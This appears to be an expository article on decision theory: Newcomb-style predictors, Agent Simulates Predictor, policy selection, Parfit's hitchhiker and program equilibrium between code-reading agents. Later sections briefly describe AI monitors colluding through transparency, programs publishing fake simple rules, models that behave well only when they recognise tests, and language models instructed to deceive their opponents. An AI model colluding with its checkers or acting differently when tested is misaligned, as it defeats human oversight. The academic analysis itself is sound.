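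Such an agent may struggle to justify any particular figure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that one can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same decision, but here no agents are clearly similar. Even earlier models from the same company may not be similar enough, since in the 25-model study cooperation could change greatly from one generation to the next.

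The earlier agents' knowledge also matters. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum essay on a similar puzzle, makes an exception for cases where the earlier subjects, unlike the present one, didn't know that their choices were linked to the outcome. A superhuman agent that has studied the predictor may differ from earlier agents in this way, so their choices could be a poor guide to its own even if it resembles them in other respects.

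The predictor must still either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If it leaves the box empty for every unfamiliar agent, and the agent knows this, then the agent should take both boxes according to both EDT and CDT, and it gets $1,000. To get the million, the agent would have to give the predictor some other way to foresee its choice.

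## When the target can work out the prediction

A target that can run the predictor's whole procedure can calculate the forecast and know what is in the opaque box before it chooses, even if it doesn't know which group it belongs to. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a problem about such a target, usually called Agent Simulates Predictor, in April 2010, after Dai and others had noticed similar trouble in prisoner's dilemmas. Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in the same discussions, published it in 2011 with a version written as computer programs.

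The target has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it in full detail. The predictor can't simulate the target. It does understand how the target makes decisions, and it knows that the target will run the simulation. The target reasons like this:

1. The simulation shows what the predictor forecast, and so what is in the opaque box.
2. The contents will be the same whichever choice the target makes.
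3. Taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000, so the target should take both.

The predictor can follow this argument without knowing what the simulation will show, because the conclusion is the same whether the box is full or empty. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the target takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A target too weak to run the simulation might have one-boxed and won $1 million.

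In Lewis and Richardson's race, the predictor and the avoider could not both finish their calculations. Here both sides can be right about each other, because the target only wants money and doesn't want to prove the forecast wrong. A weaker predictor has therefore foreseen a much stronger target's choice with a few lines of reasoning, which counts against the claim that a predictor must be at least as capable as its target.

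### Two pairs of proof-searching programs

Slepnev's programs searched for proofs about each other, but he left open what the predictor should do if it found none. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire later worked through two models in which the predictor leaves the box empty if it finds no proof. The models distinguish two ways one program can be stronger than another, by having axioms that can prove more or by being able to search for longer proofs.

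The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), which describe the whole numbers, including addition, multiplication and proof by induction. The stronger axioms, ZFC, prove everything about numbers that PA does. They also prove that PA's theorems are true, which PA can't do for ZFC.

In both models, the target checks the payoffs in order: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, then $0. For each amount, it looks for a proof that one of its two choices leads to that amount, and it makes the first choice for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor tries to prove what the target will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the target will one-box.

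| Model | Target | Predictor | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | PA, proofs of any length | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | $1,000 |

Both results depend on a fact about programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps. ZFC has a short proof that such a program gives a particular output if and only if PA can prove that it does. If PA can prove that the program gives that output, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true. Conversely, if the program gives that output, a step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a PA proof. The PA proof may be enormously long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

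When the target has the stronger axioms, the argument runs as follows:

1. The target's search has a limit, so the target is a program of this kind. It can prove in ZFC that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the target one-boxes.
2. It can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. It begins by looking for a way to get $1,001,000. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing pays that much. It would then two-box, and ZFC could prove both that it did so and that it received two different amounts. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out the other false proofs that could mislead the target before it reaches the right one.
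4. It moves on to $1,000,000, finds the proof about one-boxing and takes one box.
5. The predictor works through the proofs in PA until it reaches one that traces the target's program to this choice, and it fills the box.

LaVictoire then swaps the two sides' abilities. An endless search for a proof never finishes if no proof exists, so we have to imagine that the target has a device that reports whether there is one.

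1. The predictor's search now has a limit, so the target can trace all of it in PA and prove what is in the box.
2. If the box is full, the target can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. That is the first amount on its list, so it two-boxes.
3. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is that two-boxing pays $1,000, so it two-boxes.
4. These three steps make a short proof in ZFC that the target will two-box. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

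The forecast is correct in both models, but the target can prove different things about the box before it chooses. When the target has the stronger axioms, it proves that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes, but it can't trace the predictor's search far enough to learn more. When the target has the greater searching power, it proves that the box is empty and therefore that one-boxing pays nothing. It has no proof that the box would have been full if it had one-boxed, because PA can't establish that the predictor's theorems are true.

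*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gets the same two results with no limits on proof length. Each side has a hypothetical device that determines whether a proof exists, and one side's device is more powerful. The results therefore don't depend on the exact limits LaVictoire set.

The models don't show that computing power alone causes the harm, because the exchange also removes the target's reason to trust the predictor. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that two-boxing might be the right choice for a target that can't tell whether the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter was still worried that the target proves only the discouraging claim about one-boxing. If the target can't determine what would happen under a choice it won't make, it would presumably prove both claims about that choice or neither.

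### A bargaining game that the better predictor loses

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a game with the same difficulty. A human plays with a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

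The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well. He writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for what is left. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because any larger number would get it nothing. The human has reason not to write 10, since the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and might as well write a number that left him with nothing too.

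An agent that couldn't predict the human might do better. If each player expected the other to write 5, both would write 5, and the agent would receive $5 instead of $1. Two superintelligences could presumably also agree on an even split. The human gains because he can't foresee the agent's number and so can't adjust to it. Soares and Fallenstein compare his position to a "first mover advantage".

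They find it unsatisfactory that predictive power can harm the agent that has it. They want to define the best available decision, and the stronger agent could write any number that a weaker one could, so if it regularly ends up with less, the definition may be picking the wrong number. But once the human had written 9, no other number would have earned the agent more. The agent loses because the human can count on it to choose the best response to whatever he writes.

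It is unclear who invented the game. The paper credits it to Slepnev, but a contributor to a later discussion could not find it in the cited work and believed he had invented it himself.

### How exact the simulation has to be

LaVictoire's stronger searcher knows for certain what is in the box. A real target simulating a human predictor would probably be less sure, and a little doubt is enough to change what EDT recommends.

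Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the target makes, and the target's simulation shows an empty box. If the simulation is equally reliable for full and empty boxes, and its mistakes don't depend on the target's choice, the target can calculate how likely the box is to be full.

| Reliability of the simulation | Chance the box is full if the target one-boxes | Chance if it two-boxes | Dependence |
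|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.3% | 0.11% | 0.082 |
| 99.9% | 0.89% | 0.011% | 0.0088 |
| 99.99% | 0.090% | 0.0011% | 0.0009 |

If a 99% reliable simulation shows an empty box, the target is nearly sure that the box is empty. EDT still recommends one-boxing at the usual stakes, because one-boxing raises the chance of a million dollars by about eight percentage points and costs only $1,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the simulation is at least almost 99.99% reliable. If the simulation shows a full box instead, the chance of a million dollars depends on the choice to the same degree.

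A superhuman agent could probably meet that standard if the predictor were a short program whose code it had read. Meeting it with a human predictor would be much harder, especially if AI Impacts is right about the limits on predicting human brains. Agent Simulates Predictor therefore describes a powerful AI facing a simple automatic predictor better than it describes one facing a human.

### Choosing a policy before learning the forecast

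As with an announced forecast, a target that one-boxes regardless of the forecast gets the million. It is hard to explain why a target would keep to that policy when it knows what is in the box.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend that agents choose a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each thing they might observe, and then act on it. An agent loses nothing by doing this, because it can still choose the rule of making the best of whatever it sees. But in Drescher's problem the target can deduce the forecast from the predictor's program instead of observing it, and it may do so before it has finished comparing policies. To benefit from choosing a policy, it has to choose before it deduces the forecast.

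*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) makes this precise with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market where simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true. The target runs the algorithm briefly, uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, and then runs it for much longer. The policy determines how the target will use the later, better probabilities.

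Suppose, for illustration, that the target can run its inductor for a million stages and the predictor can run only a thousand. If the target chooses its policy at stage 20, the predictor can reproduce that entire choice. The target doesn't know the forecast then, but it may already expect the predictor to fill the box if its policy is to one-box. If so, it adopts that policy and keeps to it at stage one million, when it can work out exactly what the predictor did.

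The target's best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor puts an amount of money in the opaque box proportional to its confidence that the target will one-box, the target should always one-box. If it fills the box whenever its confidence reaches 95%, the target can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and take both boxes the rest of the time, collecting the extra $1,000.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no rule for how early to choose. If the target chooses too early, the inductor's opinions are close to nonsense, and the target may commit itself to a foolish policy. If it waits too long, it already knows the forecast. In another of his examples, a programmer examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. To see a benefit in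 planting flowers, it must choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists, which is impossible if its starting axioms already describe it as existing.

In the comments, Richard Ngo suggests letting an early stage decide how a later stage should choose the policy. Martín Soto replies that extra stages give some protection but leave the same trade-off, because an agent can't know which facts to ignore unless it has thought about them or was lucky in where it started.

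The method also seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. It sometimes tries an action at random to learn, and if it crosses for that reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross on purpose. But suppose it had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can follow this reasoning can prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the failure, provided the early stage gets longer as the agent's computing power grows. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

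Dai had earlier proposed a related method, UDT2, in which the agent rewrites itself as a fixed program. His example in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* involves two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, who each get $10 if they choose different options without communicating. Each copy rewrites itself as a program that picks option A if its number is 1 and option B otherwise. Dai thought UDT2 also solved Drescher's problem, but he skipped the details.

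A policy chosen early also stays fixed. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wishing to replace itself, but he didn't expect his method to produce one.

### Learning to trust the predictor

Other repairs let the target act on its latest opinions but change what those opinions are about. One proposal has the target assign probabilities to claims it can't prove. A target that reasons in PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, but it might consider this 99% likely. The target would then expect the predictor's proofs about it to be correct, which gives it a reason to one-box.

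The proposal's author had no proof that the target would one-box, and took seriously the objection that the target might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so the predictor could have proved that the target would one-box and filled the box. Two-boxing would then appear to yield $1,001,000. The author concluded that the method works only if the target doesn't trust itself too much, and expected such distrust to have terrible consequences when the target had to plan a series of decisions.

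Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* considers an agent that meets the predictor repeatedly, estimates its payoffs with a logical inductor and occasionally tries an action at random. The predictor is too weak to foresee these experiments, so when the agent two-boxes as an experiment, the box is as full as usual. Like Bell and colleagues' learning programs, the agent learns to two-box and ends up with $1,000 a round.

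Asymptotic decision theory avoids this by evaluating whole strategies. The agent has a list of models of its situation, each of which takes in a strategy and returns a payoff. It discards models that give the wrong payoff for the strategy it actually follows, and of those that remain, it uses the one that predicts the highest payoff. In the correct model of Drescher's problem, the strategy is an input to both the predictor's reasoning and the target's choice. The model therefore returns $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box", so an agent that settles on it learns to one-box without needing random experiments.

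The agent's optimism makes it unreliable if the list of models is infinite. Suppose the agent gets an electric shock each time it presses a button. One model predicts one shock and then rewards forever, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts a reward on the next press, so it keeps pressing. The theory is therefore limited to finite lists, and it handles single choices rather than sequences.

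An earlier paper on the theory claimed that the agent would eventually do at least as well as any strategy it considered. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a counterexample. A predictor forecasts which of two boxes an agent that follows the theory will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which makes it worth $10 to the agent. The agent ends up taking each box about half the time and averages roughly $5, while anyone who always took the same box would average about $500. It was still an open conjecture that the theory does well on all suitably fair problems.

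### Whether two-boxing is a mistake here

A two-boxer can argue that there is nothing to repair. Once the target is certain of what is in the box, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. On this view, the target made the best choice open to it, and it is poor because the predictor never offered it a million dollars.

The disagreement is easiest to see when the predictor makes a mistake. Suppose it recognises a firm one-boxing policy 99% of the time. Targets with that policy average $990,000, but one in a hundred calculates that its box is empty and still takes only that box. A two-boxer thinks that target gives up $1,000 for nothing. A defender of the policy replies that if a target would make an exception for empty boxes, the predictor would have less reason to expect it to one-box.

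Others question whether the problem is a fair test. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory can do well on every problem, since a problem could punish everyone who doesn't choose the alphabetically first option. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, however it reaches the decision. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong asks whether this problem is fair in the same sense. The predictor can understand a simple method of choosing but may be wrong about a complicated one, so two targets that both one-box could find different amounts in the box.

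One commenter in that discussion had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT. None of them includes ordinary programs with limited computing power, and Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit into any of them. The commenter agreed with Leong that the problem seems unfair, but left open whether a better definition would include it.

Another reply is to consider a long series of these problems, in which each predictor knows the results of all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from this record will eventually recognise a target that always one-boxes, whatever its code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the target's policy, so the problem is fair in the long run. This reply helps less when the target meets the predictor only once, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has no record of the target's choices.

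A third contributor judges a problem by whether it captures something that happens in the real world, and thinks this one does because it came from bargaining. Leong answers that real situations can be unfair too. He accepts that predictive power can harm its owner when other agents are involved, and that they may even have reason to get rid of a player that has become too rational.

Leong also suspects that a theory that did well on problems like this one would do badly on others. His opponent replies that an agent could identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it, so a single theory could handle both. The reply works only if the agent can recognise the problem before it calculates the forecast, using reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow. Stuart Armstrong suggested having an agent look for such problems at the very start, but Demski objected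 that its earliest opinions wouldn't be good enough to detect them.

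## Why a capable agent may make itself predictable

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the target misses out on $1 million because the predictor expects it to use its greater computing power. The target would be richer if the predictor could see that it wouldn't use that power. So an agent that wants the million in Newcomb's problem has a reason to help the predictor, though people who doubt that anyone could predict a superhuman agent often imagine one that resists prediction, or at least does nothing to help.

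### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but can't pay until they arrive. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he never acts against his own interests, so he wouldn't pay once he was home. He therefore can't convincingly promise to pay, and the driver has no reason to take him. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, takes the lesson to be that people are often worse off if they are disposed never to be self-denying.

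In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The table shows the traveller's average loss, including with a driver who is right only 60% of the time.

| What the traveller would do in the city | Driver right 99% of the time | Driver right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $400,600 |
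| Refuse | $990,000 | $600,000 |

The disposition to pay is worth having if the driver's predictions are more than about 50.03% accurate. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the driver may only need to be fairly good at reading faces.

The driver only has to judge whether the traveller will pay, and a traveller who will pay wants her to judge correctly. If she leaves behind everyone she can't read, a highly intelligent traveller whose face reveals nothing will die in the desert, even if he sincerely means to pay.

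The traveller wants the driver to be able to predict what he will do because she can withhold something he needs. A superhuman agent that could take what it wanted from people would have less reason to let them foresee its choices. This reply to the objection is therefore most convincing for capable agents that still depend on weaker ones.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

Under both CDT and EDT, the traveller should not pay once he reaches the city. Under CDT, this is because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT, paying would be evidence of the rescue if he were unsure of it, but he already knows he is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the agent can see the million before it chooses. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it would take one box if it couldn't see the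 money and both if it could. Under FDT, the agent should pay the driver and take one box, even after seeing how the prediction turned out.

A CDT agent would benefit from binding itself before the driver looks at its face, because this can change what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in any already under way.

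Suppose a CDT agent first hears about Newcomb's problem on Monday and can rewrite its own code. One predictor copied the code last Friday, and another will copy it on Tuesday. The agent will rewrite itself to one-box for the second predictor, because doing so can still affect that prediction. It will keep two-boxing for the first, unless it suspects it is inside that predictor's simulation. Both predictors may forecast correctly, but the agent has a reason to help only the second.

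Some proponents of causal decision theory (CDT) accept this inconsistency as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. A defender of CDT can reply that only the binding changes the prediction, since the later action has no effect on it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* adds that CDT agents may often face this difficulty, because opponents in games commonly model each other.

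### Making the choice easy to foresee

A target can make itself predictable through a commitment that the predictor can see. Suppose that before the predictor fills the boxes, the target signs an enforceable contract to give up $5,000 if it takes the transparent box. Two-boxing then leaves it $4,000 worse off than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box holds, so even a CDT agent will take one box. Anyone who reads the contract and knows that the target wants money can predict this without following the rest of the target's reasoning.

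A target that controls its own code could publish a short rule, such as "take only the opaque box, whatever you have worked out about its contents". A predictor can check ten lines of code much more easily than ten million, provided nothing else in the program can override those ten lines. But the rule also applies when an exception would be sensible, for example if the target discovers that the predictor never had a million dollars.

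In discussions of Agent Simulates Predictor, Vladimir Nesov suggested that the target could decide quickly, using only a small fraction of its resources, and not simulate the predictor. The predictor would then have a chance of working out what the target will do. For example, the slow predictor that couldn't simulate half an hour of its target's thinking in three days would need only 3 hours and 20 minutes if the target settled its choice irrevocably in the first minute and spent the other 29 on something else.

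Demski's method of choosing a policy early did not specify how early to choose. In his exchange with Kosoy, he suggested that an agent could practise on many small problems and learn when deciding early helps. He admitted that it might learn this too late, and would then probably do best to two-box. Kosoy described a repeated game in which the predictor succeeds as long as the target runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to simulate. A target could learn from experience that it does best by cooperating and using little computation to think.

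### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own program.

Take Fourny's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 to the other's 0. Both players submit this program:

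> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Later writers call this program CliqueBot.

CliqueBot predicts its copy's choice by comparing two files, which takes hardly any computing power. The players who submit the programs may be far more intelligent than the programs are. If a superhuman player submits two lines of code, its opponent only has to predict what those lines will do.

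The weakness of CliqueBot is that it defects against a program that behaves identically but has an extra space in its text. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a program called FairBot avoids this by cooperating if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem, which prevented the parent at the dam from trusting its successor, here lets them cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the argument in a form close to this:

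1. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate itself. φ will then be true.
3. Peano arithmetic can establish step 2 from the programs' code, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even when written in different programming languages.

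This FairBot searches without limit, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two copies with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is large enough. With a very small limit, they find no proof and defect. Levine lists the size of the necessary limit as an open problem, so we can't yet tell from the theorem whether a practical program could do this.

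Programs can cooperate by using simulation instead of proof. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it. When it meets its copy, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. However, an unconditional defector can exploit the program 5% of the time.

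*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that simulating the other program works even when that program is hard to interpret. With three players, however, each simulation may start two more. If each had a 5% chance of stopping without simulating anyone, it would start 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations would keep growing.

### How much the players have to see

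In most real situations, agents see only part of how others make decisions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, varied how much eight programs could learn about one another in a prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. They also varied the programs' caution, or how sure each had to be that its opponent was a suitable partner before it cooperated.

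When programs had to be 80% sure and learned about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50% sure needed a transparency of 0.14, and programs that had to be certain needed full transparency. The sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurred at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

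Under full transparency, the FairBot with a limit on proof length was the only program that both players used at least some of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider all of this cooperation desirable, because AI systems meant to check one another could use transparency to collude.

Language models can predict what many short programs will do by reading their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was meaningless. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

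Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs and revise them after reading their opponents' code. Models told to deceive their opponents sometimes wrote misleading programs, but they didn't earn much more than those opponents. This is encouraging for predictors, although the players were copies of the same model, so the deceivers had no great advantage in ability.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies in plain English, which a language model interprets. One player decides whether to share 60 units equally or keep them all, after reading how the other would decide in the same position. Strategies that shared with cooperators and kept everything when paired with exploiters did best. Always sharing and always keeping were both weakly dominated, meaning that for each, some other strategy never did worse and sometimes did better.

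Glass also calculates how much an agent loses by being hard to read. Money has diminishing value in this game, so receiving one equal share makes up for giving about five. A cooperative strategy therefore loses about five times as much when another player mistakes it for an exploiter as when it shares with someone unnecessarily.

### Real simplicity and a show of it

A target that intends to two-box also wants to look like a simple one-boxer. It could publish the ten-line rule and run a different program, or hide an exception in code that the predictor can't follow. Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes. They prove that if nobody chooses a program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual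 defection.

Tests alone don't solve this problem, because a program that can tell when it is being tested can behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. A superhuman target may be better at recognising tests than its predictor is at disguising them. A weaker predictor would be safer if it could read the target's code, the code were short enough to check, and it had independent evidence that the target would run that code.

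Imperfect evidence can still be useful. Suppose 90% of one-boxers publish a simple rule and 60% of two-boxers publish a convincing fake. A predictor that fills the box for everyone with such a rule has a dependence of 0.3, far more than EDT requires. But if faking takes no effort and can't be detected, two-boxers have good reason to publish fake rules as often as one-boxers publish real ones, and the dependence falls to zero.

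A sincere cooperator may also be too complicated to recognise. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow-moving versions of FairBot, which would cooperate with a partner they could verify. Yet any program of the kind they study that defects against unconditional defectors will not reach mutual cooperation with any version beyond some point in the series. Reading unfamiliar code can be harder still. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

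### When others can take advantage

A program that always cooperates is the easiest to predict and also the easiest to exploit. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. They see no reason to reward an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on one's own.

Even a small difference in a program's default action can leave it open to exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues' library includes one program that defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, and another that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had listed the result of a match between these two among ten open problems about such games.

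Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches must therefore both succeed or both fail, so the programs take opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while the more trusting program cooperates and loses.

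An agent may want others to foresee some of its choices and not others. A company that won't pay a ransom gains if extortionists can foresee this, but one that will pay is better off if they can't. In Death in Damascus, the man dies if Death correctly predicts which city he will be in, so he should be as unpredictable as he can.

Predictability can also start a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. Suppose two agents each write down a dollar amount and receive it only if the two amounts add up to at most $10. An agent that visibly commits to $9 first can leave the other with $1. If both wait, they split the money evenly, but if both commit to $9 before seeing what the other has done, they get nothing.

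With these payoffs, committing and waiting are equally good when the other agent commits 80% of the time. If both agents commit that often, they collide in 64% of games and average $1.80 each, compared with $5 if neither tried to go first. The race also rewards agents for deciding before they have thought carefully, so deciding early, as Nesov suggested, is riskier against a rival than against a neutral predictor.

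Conditional commitments can prevent some of these collisions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side binds itself to perform only if the other does too. An agent could commit to writing 5 if the other agent makes the same commitment. This doesn't help if one agent insists on an even split and the other on 6 to 4. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these outcomes include average payoffs of 2.4 for one player and 1.2 for the other. Barasz and colleagues say their methods give no insight into how to settle conflicts in which agents insist on different outcomes.

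Newcomb's predictor usually has no stake in the money and only wants to be right. So a target can commit to one-boxing without setting off a race, as long as it commits before the forecast and in a way the predictor can check.
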